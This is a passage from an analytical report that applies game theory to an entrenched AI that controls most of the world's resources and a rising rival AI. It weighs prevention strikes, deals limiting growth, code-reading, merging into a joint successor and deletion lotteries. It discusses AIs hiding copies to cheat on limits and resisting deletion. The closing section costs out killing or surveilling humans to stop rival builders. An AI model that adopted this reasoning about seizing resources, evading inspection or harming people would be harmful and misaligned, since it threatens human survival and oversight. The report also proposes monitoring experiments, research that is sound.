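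Strikes on such weak evidence would also make the threat less effective. People refrain from building a rival because they expect the entrenched AI to leave them alone if they refrain. If it often attacked people who had built nothing, refraining would mean giving up their best hope of defeating it for little safety in return, so more people would build. The rise in q would then justify still more strikes. An entrenched AI could avoid this spiral by getting better at telling real projects from imaginary ones, and people who didn't intend to build a rival would have good reason to help it.

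## The view that a deal limiting the rival's growth is better than prevention

Powell's condition for an early attack assumes that neither AI can change the rival's growth in strength. But if the two could bargain over that growth as well as resources, the rival might offer to stay weak, and the entrenched AI would lose its reason to attack.

States have made offers like this. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's so that Britain would not feel the need to attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, gives this example and suspects that such restraint is more common than the record shows, because many states never build what would alarm their neighbors.

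### How giving up strength makes a promise believable

Chadefaux first reproduces the commitment problem in a game of two rounds. In each round, the rising side proposes a division, and the declining side accepts it or fights. A fight has a one-time cost, and the winner keeps everything until the game ends. If the rising side's chance of winning is p₁ in the first round and p₂ in the second, the two sides are certain to fight when

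p₂ > [(1 + δ)p₁ + (1 − δ)c] / δ

where δ is the declining side's discount factor and c is its cost of fighting. If it cares equally about both rounds, δ is 1 and the condition is simply p₂ > 2p₁. A rise from 0.02 to anything above 0.04 would then be enough. The cost of fighting drops out because the rising side makes the offers, so it would claim everything that peace saved in the second round.

In Chadefaux's second game, each side's chance of winning depends on how many goods it holds that are separate from the prize and have no other use, such as weapons. The rising side now proposes how to divide both the weapons and the prize, and the two sides never fight.

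The proof relies on an offer to leave the weapons where they are and divide the prize according to the present odds of winning. The odds can't change by the next round because the weapons haven't moved. The declining side therefore gets at least as much as it could expect from fighting, and accepts. The rising side gets what it could expect to win, without the losses of a fight. It may be able to make an offer that suits it even better, but it will never prefer one that starts a war.

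The rising side has given up the means of becoming strong, so it will have nothing to gain from breaking its word. The declining side therefore doesn't need to trust the rising side to behave well once strong.

However, strength in this game comes entirely from goods that the parties can trade, so it leaves out growth that they can't trade away, such as an AI's discovery of a better algorithm. Chadefaux has therefore shown only that growth need not lead to a fight if a deal can control everything that causes it.

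### What the two AIs would gain

If a deal keeps the rival's chance of winning at 0.02, every round is like the main example, so neither AI has a reason to break the deal as long as it gives the rival a share between 0.019 and 0.069.

The deal can allow the rival some growth. By Powell's condition, the entrenched AI can let the rival's chance of winning rise by up to about 0.053, to 0.073. But the rival's share has to be large enough for the strength it will reach. With a share of 0.019, the rival would want to fight as soon as it grew at all. With 0.044, it would prefer the deal until its chance reached 0.046, and with 0.069, until its chance reached 0.073. The entrenched AI can therefore offer a small share with a strict limit on growth or a larger share with a looser one.

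The rival would rather grow and get a 0.285 share later. But if the entrenched AI would see it growing and attack, the rival's alternative to a deal is a fight, so it does better to stay weak and accept the 0.044 share it gets under the Nash bargaining solution.

The entrenched AI gains too, though policing the limit would use up part of its gain. At a share of 0.044, it can spend up to 0.025 of all resources on policing before fighting becomes its better option.

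Stopping people from building a rival may still use fewer resources than a deal. With a 10% chance of a rival, this is true if prevention uses less than 0.0044 plus a tenth of what policing would take.

### Third parties

Chadefaux's theorem covers two parties, and he shows that it can fail with three. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbor also becomes weaker against the others. If it stands to lose more to them than it would save by avoiding war with the first, it may prefer war to disarming.

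A rival AI might have the same problem. If it agreed to stay weak, the next AI that people built could threaten it, and its own builders might try to shut it down for making peace with their enemy. The entrenched AI could offer protection, probably without much effort, but the rival would then depend on its opponent to survive.

A deal with one rival also gives its builders a reason to build another, if they benefit from whatever their AI receives. This incentive is weaker if the builders don't share the rival's goals, because the resources it receives would then be of little use to them. Suppose the entrenched AI settled with ten rivals in succession and gave each 4.4% of what it still had. It would be left with about 64% of all resources. This is better than the 49% it could expect after fighting all ten, but much worse than settling once and then stopping the builders. The ten rivals might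 also combine their strength.

### Payments that make the rival stronger

In Chadefaux's second game, weapons and the prize are separate goods. But an AI might want matter, energy and computers for their own sake and could also use them to fight. Giving them to the rival as part of a deal could therefore increase the power that the deal was meant to limit.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies the case in which the prize is the only source of strength. In this model, mentioned earlier, one state takes territory from another a little at a time. The proof that they never fight requires that territory is perfectly divisible, that neither state likes gambling, and that the chance of winning changes smoothly with territory.

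The outcome depends on how much territory affects the odds of winning a war. If a little more territory makes a state much more likely to win, the state that starts well ahead gradually absorbs the other without a war. If territory matters less, even quite unequal states move toward a roughly equal division.

To apply this to the two AIs, let k be the amount by which the rival's chance of winning rises for each unit of resources it holds, so that a share of x gives it a chance of 0.02 + kx. Suppose it starts with nothing and the entrenched AI always pays just enough to prevent a fight. The payments then grow until the rival's share equals what it could expect from fighting with that share:

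x = 0.95 × (0.02 + kx)

| Effect of resources on the rival's chance of winning (k) | Rival's share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 |
| 0.50 | 0.036 |
| 0.80 | 0.079 |
| 0.96 | 0.216 |
| 1.00 | 0.380 |

If both AIs were equally patient, the entrenched AI would still prefer the outcomes in the lower rows to a fight, disastrous as they look for it, because the rival's share would grow very slowly. With k at 0.96 and a discount factor of 0.99, the rival's first share is only about 0.0002. The rival accepts so little because even that share makes it slightly stronger, which gets it a larger one later. To the rival, the whole series is worth the same as a constant share of 0.019.

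Unequal patience can make this arrangement fail, which is another of Chadefaux's exceptions. Fearon gives both states the same discount factor. Chadefaux lets them differ and finds that they may fight if the declining side is more patient than the rising side. A rival that cares only about the present round will refuse 0.0002 and demand 0.019 at once, then 0.036, then 0.052, and so on toward 0.216. A patient entrenched AI would rather fight for an expected 0.931 than end up with 0.784. A new AI might well be impatient, for example if it expected its builders to replace it soon.

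Peace can also fail if strength jumps instead of rising smoothly, or if resources come only in fixed units. But in Fearon's model, these conditions cause a war only when one side would rather fight than keep the present division. A rival with a 2% chance of winning and a share of 0.044 does better by keeping its share than by fighting, so the two AIs could stop before the jump.

The entrenched AI might avoid the problem by giving the rival resources that are useless in a fight, such as those in distant galaxies. The rival could use them there but could not bring them back for a very long time, which would keep k low for a while. However, a distant colony would be hard to watch and might eventually become dangerous. An impatient rival would also put little value on resources it had to wait for.

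The entrenched AI can avoid strengthening the rival now by delaying transfers or by making them in finished goods. If the rival wants thumbtacks, the entrenched AI could make them itself and never hand over the metal or the factories. With either method, the rival has to rely on the entrenched AI to deliver, so it should refuse to disarm completely. If it keeps a 2% chance of winning, it can fight if the transfers fall below 0.019, but it can do nothing once it has given up all its strength. As Chadefaux points out, a side that concedes too much strength faces a commitment problem of its own.

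### Paying the rival not to grow

The rival may also have to spend resources to become stronger. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models a state that chooses whether to pay for a nuclear weapons program that would strengthen it. The state doesn't start a program if weapons are too expensive or, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, if its opponent would see the program and attack to stop it. Otherwise, the opponent offers it concessions not to build, and it accepts immediately.

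A state that took the money and built anyway would lose later payments, which come in every round and depend on its not building. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about the model, explains that the state prefers steady payments to weapons it would have to pay for. The opponent keeps paying because the state would start building if the payments stopped.

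The next table applies this to the two AIs and gives the resources needed for growth as an average per round. It assumes that the entrenched AI makes the offers and would notice the rival's growth in time to attack.

| Rival's chance of winning if it grows | Resources it must use to grow | What happens | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.05 | Growing is not worthwhile | 0.019 |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | The entrenched AI pays it not to grow | 0.037 |
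| 0.30 | 0.02 | The threat of attack deters it from growing | 0.019 |

In the second row, growth would bring the rival 0.057 but use up 0.02, so it accepts 0.037. The entrenched AI keeps 0.963 instead of the 0.943 it would have if the rival grew.

The third row undermines the case for attacking a rival that could grow quickly. If the rival can choose whether to grow, and the entrenched AI can see that choice, the entrenched AI can hold off and threaten to attack if growth starts. The rival then stays weak, and the entrenched AI keeps a share of 0.981 without a fight. Powell's argument for attacking at once applies to a rival that can't help growing, or that can grow before the entrenched AI reacts.

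Spaniel also finds that a rising state can benefit when building takes more resources. Suppose the rival could reach a chance of 0.08 before the entrenched AI could react. If growth used no resources, the rival would demand 0.076 to refrain, and the entrenched AI would attack rather than concede that much. If growth used resources worth 0.02, the rival would accept 0.056, and both would be better off than in a fight. Another post on Duck of Minerva argues that weapons inspections work partly by increasing the resources needed to build, which makes a promise not to build more credible.

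Such deals can still fail. One of the two main explanations Spaniel gave in a talk, *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), is that a state may expect to lose its ability to build weapons, after which its opponent would have no reason to keep making concessions. *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel 2015) describes a similar case, in which the opponent can't credibly threaten to attack now but will be able to later, so the state has to build before then.

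This seems a serious problem for the two AIs. The entrenched AI has nearly all the resources and may keep improving, so the rival could expect to lose its chance to grow. If it could grow at once without triggering an attack, it would do better to do so than to accept payments that would soon stop. A large payment at the start would solve this, but only if the rival couldn't use it to become stronger.

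The other explanation is uncertainty about what the state can build or has already built. An entrenched AI that thinks its rival probably can't grow may offer too little, and the rival may then grow. Refusing to deal is also risky. In a model of proliferation summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative, if there is no deal, the stronger state watches the weapons program and attacks once success seems imminent. Whether it acts in time depends partly on luck, and it sometimes attacks by mistake.

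### Promising restraint without giving up strength

A rising power might prefer to keep growing and promise not to abuse its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could make such a promise if it seemed likely to gain overwhelming power from AI. Other governments might fear for their countries' survival and attack before that happened. The United States is not a weak newcomer, but it would be the rising side, like the rival AI in this report.

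In Patell and Guest's formal model, the United States may be restrained or aggressive, and other governments don't know which. It can try to reassure them by accepting a loss. In the model, a loss it bears whatever it does later is useless, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack and would also accept the loss. A penalty that it suffers only if it breaks its promise can work, but the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise.

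A weak rival would struggle to meet this condition. If it had a share of 0.044 and could get 0.285 by growing, it would gain 0.241 by breaking its promise, so it would have to put up a deposit worth more than five times everything it owned.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep AI chips in another jurisdiction, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its promise. Similarly, a rival AI could run on computers that the entrenched AI could switch off. This might work well, but mainly because the entrenched AI could limit the rival's strength by stopping its growth, so the rival's promise of restraint would hardly matter.

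Intentions can also change. In the model, the threatened side should hold back only if the chance of such a change is below c/V, where c is what it would lose by attacking and V is what it would lose if the other side turned on it. An entrenched AI that keeps 0.956 under a deal would lose 0.025 by attacking and 0.241 if the rival grew and broke its promise, so it can accept about a 10% chance that the rival will change. If the rival had a 1% chance of changing in each round, the cumulative chance would pass that level in the 11th round.

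Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which other governments doubt that AI could bring such an advantage, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it against them. Suppose the entrenched AI has the same three doubts about its rival and thinks each condition is 50% likely to hold, given the ones before it. The chance that all three hold is then 12.5%, and the entrenched AI attacks. If a partly convincing promise lowers the last condition's probability to 40%, the chance that all three hold falls to 10%, and the entrenched AI settles.

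But a promise of restraint can reassure only if there is real doubt about what the rising side wants. The United States, for example, might have no wish to dominate other countries. A rival AI that wants as many resources as possible, however, would break its promise whenever it gained by doing so, and an entrenched AI that knew this would ignore the promise. Promises are therefore more useful to an AI with modest wants, while one that wants everything has to accept a limit on its strength instead.

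### When strength is software

Other states can count a navy's ships and watch it scrap them, but an AI's abilities depend largely on software, which it can copy and hide. The rival could delete itself from every known computer and keep a copy elsewhere. Patell and Guest have the same worry about their strongest proposal, which is to make AIs unable or unwilling to threaten other countries. Other governments would have to be sure that there were no secret AIs, and that the known ones would not help build successors without the restriction.

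Chadefaux considers an older version of this objection, that states can't hand over knowledge, training or morale, which some writers think matter more than land. He replies that these are of little use without a material base, and that Luxembourg will never match Russia's military power however advanced its technology. A hidden copy of the rival is likewise harmless until it has computers and electricity, and the entrenched AI controls nearly all of both.

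He suggests treating power as M^a × I^(1−a), where M stands for material capabilities, I for immaterial ones, and a for how much the material ones matter. By this formula, a deal can offset any improvement in software with a cut in hardware. If a is 0.5 and the rival's software becomes four times as good relative to its opponent's, the deal has to cut the rival's hardware to a quarter. If a is 0.25, the hardware has to be cut to 1/64.

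A fixed limit on computers would therefore not hold the rival's strength constant. The entrenched AI would have to keep tightening the limit, and to tighten it by the right amount it would have to know how good the rival's software had become, which the rival would have reason to hide.

A larger share can make up for some of this uncertainty. Suppose a rival that cheats successfully grows until it can get 0.285, while a rival that is caught has to fight for an expected 0.019. The next table shows how likely success can be before the rival prefers to cheat. The last column gives the highest chance of an unplanned change in the rival's goals that the entrenched AI should accept rather than attack.

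| Rival's share | Rival stays honest if its chance of cheating successfully is below | Highest acceptable chance of a change in its goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.019 | 0% | 19% |
| 0.030 | 4% | 15% |
| 0.044 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.069 | 19% | 0% |

A generous share gives the rival more to lose by cheating, but it leaves the entrenched AI less reason to take the risk that the rival will change. Under Nash's solution, the deal can survive if hidden growth would succeed less than about 9% of the time. If it would succeed more than about 19% of the time, no share that the entrenched AI would be willing to give can stop the rival from cheating.

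## Whether two AIs could bind themselves to a division

Those who expect an entrenched AI to settle with a rival and those who expect it to prevent one disagree mainly about whether the two AIs could hold each other to a deal. Suppose the rival accepts a share of 0.044, disarms and promises not to grow. If it then grows in secret, it can later get 0.285. If the entrenched AI stops handing over the share once the rival has disarmed, the rival gets nothing. If both break the deal, they fight on the original terms. Each cell below gives the rival's share, then the entrenched AI's.

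| | Entrenched AI keeps the deal | Entrenched AI breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps the deal | 0.044 and 0.956 | 0 and 1 |
| Rival breaks it | 0.285 and 0.715 | 0.019 and 0.931 |

Each AI does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other does. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who follow their own interests end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Here the two AIs fight and get an expected 0.019 and 0.931, when keeping the deal would have given them 0.044 and 0.956.

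If the two AIs could bind themselves to a division, prevention would also be less valuable. This is especially true against rivals that an attack would miss, because they can take the largest share if nothing binds them.

### Reading each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

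The simplest cooperative program keeps the deal if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise breaks it. If both AIs submit this program, both keep the deal. If the rival switches to a program that cheats, the code no longer matches, so the entrenched AI's program breaks the deal too and the rival gets 0.019 instead of 0.044. The entrenched AI would likewise drop from 0.956 to 0.931 if it switched.

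This equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Two AIs with different builders would also fail the test.

Critch's alternative works even if the two programs have different code. Each program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. This seems circular when two such programs meet, but they cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, anyone who can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the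 statement would be true. The statement is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate if the search limit is high enough.

Programs can also simulate each other instead of looking for proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider this approach more practical. If two programs behave identically, a simulating program treats them alike, even if their code differs. But unless the programs share a source of random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

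The outcome depends on what each side has to prove. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) pair Critch's program with one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. They prove that this second program always cooperates and Critch's program always defects. An entrenched AI that kept the deal unless it could prove that the rival would cheat might end up in the same position as the second program, with 0.715.

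Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds spread. When the programs could read each other fully, every population ended in complete cooperation. When they could learn less about each other, cooperation generally fell.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that reading code achieves nothing if each player can always change what it does without changing what its opponent sees. The only stable outcomes are then those of the original game, in which both AIs break the deal. They give the example of a program that others have watched only on certain test inputs and that can behave differently on all the rest. A rival could similarly obey a limit on every computer that the entrenched AI inspects and grow on one it doesn't inspect.

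Two AIs that can fully read each other's code can enforce a division, but this transparency doesn't determine which one. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any outcome that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves. For the two AIs, this includes every share for the rival between 0.019 and 0.069. Fighting also remains an equilibrium, because an AI gains nothing by keeping a deal that its opponent will break regardless.

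These theorems concern short programs, whereas a modern AI is a network of billions of numbers that no one fully understands. A forum post, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023), compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that a program can change after its opponent has inspected it. This is the main worry with a rival that might grow, because it would grow largely by replacing its own code with something better.

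However, the rival may not have to read anything if it agrees not to grow but keeps its 2% chance of winning. It could then fight if the payments stopped, so the entrenched AI does better to keep paying. Only the entrenched AI would have to check its opponent, and it has far more computing power for the task.

### Merging

If promises are too hard to check, the two AIs could merge. The idea goes back at least to a mailing-list message by Dai (2008), *trade or merge?*. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which requires them to bargain and enforce contracts. They can also merge, which avoids some of this, but the merged company then has to keep its own managers and workers in line indefinitely. Dai argues that AIs could merge without this lasting burden by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and transferring everything they own to it.

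The two AIs would have to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thinks this is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, because an existing AI may have something to hide, while both parties can watch a new one from the start. The merger also removes the danger from Δ, since no separate rival is left to grow.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could adopt a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to confirm that each had done so. Dai saw that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain. An entrenched AI and its rival lack a third party from the start.

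Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), writing that AIs would probably coordinate far more easily than people do. Someone objected that an AI's goals may lie somewhere inside a neural network, in a form that nobody can write down. Dai answered that the AIs would only have to isolate the relevant parts of their networks, and that AIs with separable goals would outcompete those without. This answer applies better to a world of many competing AIs than to one with a single entrenched AI, which may have had no competitors for years.

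The same reply suggested that AIs might find it harder than people to keep agreements, because a program can copy itself anywhere and break its word from there, while a person has a body and is easy to find and punish. This objection applies more to the rival than to the entrenched AI, which holds nearly all the world's resources and can't easily hide them.

The post also mentions that if the rival's builders can shut it down or change its goals, it can't merge with an AI that doesn't accept the same control. A rival that stays under human control may therefore be unable to make this kind of deal.

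### When the two AIs disagree about p

A weighted average of goals has a flaw if the merging parties hold different beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two players who build a machine to act for both. He asks which instructions are efficient, meaning that no others would help one player without hurting the other.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.90 × 30 = 27. Critch proves that no robot with fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's interests can do as well for both.

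The general theorem shows that an efficient machine must use each player's own beliefs to judge what would serve that player. After each observation, it must also multiply each player's weight by the probability that player had given to what the machine saw, so over time it favors whoever predicted better. The players would agree to this beforehand because each expects to be the better predictor.

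The two AIs could disagree in this way about p, the rival's chance of winning. If the rival puts p at 0.10 and the entrenched AI puts it at 0.02, no fixed share satisfies both, because the rival wants at least 0.095 and the entrenched AI would not concede that much.

A bet can satisfy both. Suppose they agree on a simulated war as a fair test, and that each expects the rival to win it with the same probability as a real one. If the rival wins the simulation, it gets everything. If it loses, it gets 0.022. By its own estimate, the rival can expect

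0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.022 = 0.12

and the entrenched AI, by its own estimate, can expect

0.98 × 0.978 = 0.958

Each figure is higher than what that AI expects from a fight. The two figures add up to more than 1 because at least one of the AIs is wrong. Nash's bargaining solution selects these terms.

The stakes are this extreme because both AIs are risk-neutral, and the adjustment is milder for more cautious AIs. If each AI's utility is the logarithm of its share, a merged AI divides resources in proportion to the weights. A win in the simulation multiplies the rival's weight by 0.10/0.02 = 5 relative to its opponent's, and a loss multiplies it by 0.90/0.98 = 0.92. A rival that started with a share of 0.044 would have 0.187 after a win and 0.041 after a loss.

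Critch assumes that each player knows the other's beliefs but keeps its own, and lists the incentive to misreport beliefs as an unsolved problem. In this example, the bet discourages bluffing. A rival that knew its chance was 0.02 but claimed 0.10 would get these terms and could expect 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.022, or slightly less than 0.042. If it told the truth, it would get 0.044.

But someone has to enforce the outcome, because an entrenched AI that lost the simulation would still have all its resources and could refuse to hand them over. If the two had already merged, the merged AI would start serving the rival's goals, and no separate entrenched AI would remain to refuse. Critch's result is therefore a reason to merge rather than trade, provided that both trust the merged AI to change its priorities as agreed.

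### A successor to enforce the division

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes a merger of this sort. Agent-5, an American AI, and the AI of the Chinese company DeepCent build a joint successor whose goals mix their own. The project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the scenario in which three AIs split space 50/25/25, borrows this successor, Consensus-1, and explains in more detail how it works.

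Two of the three AIs have already made a deal with each other by then. They run hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves in the same company, so neither can seize power without the other. The deal works only while they need each other. A similar deal wouldn't work with the third AI, which is improving quickly and might soon be able to dispose of both.

So the three design Consensus-1 to be stronger than any of them and to enforce the division. The author compares this to people who submit to a government so that their neighbors can't rob them. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and those chips must be unable to run anything else. Factories need nearly a year to make enough of them.

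In the meantime, the parties have to rely on cruder methods. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new AI, and try to keep undeclared computers below 5% of the total. They also need mass surveillance to stop one of the AIs from adding to its biological weapons. The deal could collapse at any time during these months.

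An entrenched AI could tolerate an interruption of this kind. Suppose it lost the use of 90% of its resources for a whole year and valued each year at 99% of the one before. That would be equivalent to losing 0.009 of all resources every year, about a third of the 0.025 that it gains from the deal. The greater danger is that it would be much weaker while its computers were off, which might raise the rival's chance of winning.

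Even in the scenario, the AIs aren't entirely sure that they built the agreement into Consensus-1's goals correctly. The human governments accept Consensus-1 as the enforcer of an arms treaty, although they aren't intelligent enough to check its design, and it eventually betrays many of them.

### What the weaker AI can't check

In *AI-2027 Response* (2025), Gatlen Culp expects the weaker AI to have the same problem. Culp thinks it about 70% likely that DeepCent's AI could do Agent-5 enough harm to make a deal worthwhile, if negotiating it took no effort. But if Agent-5 is much more capable, it could sabotage the joint successor without DeepCent's AI noticing. The weaker AI would then demand a larger share to make up for the risk, perhaps more than the stronger one would give. Culp compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't judge quality distrust every seller.

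It seems that a weak rival could accept a deal even if it thought the promise was more likely to be false than genuine. If it gets nothing when the successor betrays it, a promised share of 0.044 is better than a fight as long as it thinks the promise is at least 43% likely to be genuine. With a promised share of 0.069, the most that the entrenched AI would concede, that threshold falls to 28%.

The entrenched AI has to be far more confident in the successor, because it is handing over nearly everything. It expects 0.956 from the deal and 0.931 from a fight, so if a faulty successor would be worthless to it, the deal is better only when the chance of a fault is below 2.6%. Even if the rival accepted 0.019, the limit would be about 5%. Culp gives only a 7.4% chance that an AI could align its own successor well enough within the one month that *AI 2027* allows. An entrenched AI could take longer,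 but the rival might grow in the meantime.

Culp's other main objection is that the AIs may be unable to extract their goals, because a network's goals may be too mixed up with the rest of it to copy into a successor. Culp gives a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to do this with over 99% accuracy, and calls all these figures intuitions.

Both objections are stronger against a merger than against a limit on growth. Under a limit, the entrenched AI keeps its goals, and its resources stay where they are. The rival has less need to inspect a stronger mind, because it can fight if the transfers stop.

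### Drawing lots

Culp suggests a deal that avoids merging. Suppose a fight between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI has a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control, and a 50% chance of destroying both. They could instead draw lots, with an 80% chance for Agent-5 and a 20% chance for DeepCent's AI, and delete the loser. This would double each AI's chance of ending up in control and remove the risk that both are destroyed.

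The odds of the draw follow the values handshake, which gives the weaker AI a share equal to p, its chance of winning a fight that has a winner. Here p is 0.20, and a fight destroys half of everything on average, so d is 0.50. Nash's solution would give the weaker AI 0.35, which is the 0.10 it could expect from fighting plus half of the 0.50 saved by not fighting. DeepCent's AI could therefore reasonably ask for better odds than Culp gives it.

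The draw has two advantages over the other proposals. It doesn't require anyone to extract an AI's goals, and it leaves only one AI, so the winner need not fear the loser's growth. Dividing the resources would leave two AIs that might fight later.

But the loser has to accept its own deletion, and at that point it would rather fight. Suppose Agent-5 takes part in the draw but fights if it loses. DeepCent's AI then ends up in control only if it wins the draw and also the fight, which has a probability of

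0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

The weaker AI would have had a 10% chance of winning by fighting at the start, so it won't agree to the draw if it expects worse odds that way. If neither AI would accept losing the draw, they fight on the original terms.

Culp recognizes this problem. The AIs would need a way to guarantee that the loser is deleted, without letting either one delete the other early, and no stronger third party exists to run it. Deletion is also hard to prove, because the loser may have hidden a copy. If an entrenched AI has a 98% chance of winning the draw, the difficulty is mostly in making it honor a loss. It could probably delete the rival if the rival lost, but 2% of the time it would have to give up everything and delete itself.

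### Experiments with language models

No experiment has tested a deal between AIs that could really fight over the world's resources. Several have tested smaller versions of the problem.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can understand each other's strategies from code. They had models read 239 programs for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing program names, and 84% of the time after they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that acted partly at random.

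They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each of ten rounds, each player could read the other's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some players to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers tried more tricks but did not score much better than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, the models relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds.

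The 88% figure is probably too low for two superintelligent AIs, because newer models are much better at reading code. But it may be too high, because the programs were short and nobody had written them to fool the reader. If the entrenched AI missed 12% of attempts to cheat, a rival that would get 0.285 by cheating undetected and 0.019 if caught would need a share of about 0.051 to stay honest. The entrenched AI could give up this much, though it is more than the rival would get under Nash's solution.

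*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of helping models cooperate. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four games in which cooperating earned the group more points but cheating earned the individual more. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone cheats, and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

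| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single game with no help | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of past behavior | 23% to 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can play on the models' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts that pay or charge players for their actions | 80% |

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In a simulated population where the more successful models spread, average payoffs rose to about 99% or more with mediators, contracts and repeated games.

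Enforcement was guaranteed in the most effective arrangements in the table, because the software carried out every contract and a mediator always did what it had announced. These results suggest that AIs would find and accept a good deal if something could enforce it, which the optimists and the pessimists already mostly agree on. Repeated games need no enforcer, but they work because a cheated player can retaliate in the next round, which it couldn't do against a rival that had grown strong enough to win.

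Without enforcement, models' promises are less reliable. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises a model lacks the tools to keep, such as a promise to remember something when it has no memory between conversations. It also cites 2026 work by Shi and colleagues in which models broke public promises when they benefited from doing so. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) compares ways of committing to a course of action in simulated bank runs, debt crises and crowdfunding, and reports that how well each works depends on the situation.

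### What finding would settle the dispute

The most useful finding would be how often one AI can cheat without being caught by another that is monitoring it. Researchers could train one model to secretly grow or copy itself while pretending to obey a limit, and give a second model access to the first one's network, records and computers. The first model should also practice against the second, since a real rival would try to do the same.

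In the main example, a share of 0.044 is enough to keep the rival from cheating if the inspector misses fewer than about 9% of attempts. If the inspector misses more than about 19%, no acceptable share is enough, and the case for attacking or preventing rivals is much stronger.

A similar test could show whether a joint successor is possible. A stronger and a weaker model would train a new model together, and the stronger one would try to give it a hidden loyalty. The weaker model would need to be only about 43% sure of fair treatment, but the stronger one would need to be at least 97% sure that the new model had the right goals.

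No single test would be conclusive, because the AIs making the deal would be far more capable than those available for experiments. Researchers would have to repeat the tests with models of different strengths to see how the results change. If inspectors reliably catch cheating by weaker models but miss it in stronger ones, an entrenched AI could police a limit on its rival's growth, but the rival would have little reason to trust a successor that they had built together. If even much stronger inspectors often miss cheating by weaker models, neither kind of deal is likely to last.

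## What prevention costs, and whether it requires killing people

If no deal between the two AIs would last, the entrenched AI has a stronger reason to stop people from building a rival. Prevention is worthwhile when it uses fewer resources than the chance of a rival times the resources the AI would lose to one. Soares thinks the easiest method is to kill everyone who might build a rival. But the AI could also watch people, take away their computing hardware, or pay them not to build one.

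| Method | Spent once | Spent for as long as people exist | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | The attack, and anything people could have provided later | Almost nothing | Some survive in hiding, with every reason to build a rival |
| Watching people | Setting up surveillance | Guards, and the land and energy that people use | Builders evade the guards |
| Removing hardware | Seizing chips and factories | Inspections, and the land and energy that people use | People keep hidden chips, or find designs that need fewer |
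| Paying people | Very little | Payments, checks, and the land and energy that people use | Someone outside the deal builds anyway |

Removing hardware may take the fewest resources, because the AI would probably want the chips for itself anyway. *Our current big stupid*, a forum post about how governments could stop dangerous AI projects, describes chip manufacturing as hundreds of times harder than enriching uranium and recommends studying its choke points. An entrenched AI could use the same choke points to stop people from making chips. Rebuilding the industry would take years, and a chip factory is much harder to hide than a program. This method is weaker against hardware that people already have, since a good enough design might run on a few hidden machines.

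The AI could also combine methods. If one project in 100 could find enough hidden chips, and guards missed one in 100 of those projects, only one in 10,000 would succeed.

### One fight or endless guarding

Killing people uses resources once, whereas guarding them uses resources indefinitely, so even light guarding could eventually use more than a war. Powell shows that this can be a reason to fight even if neither side is growing stronger.

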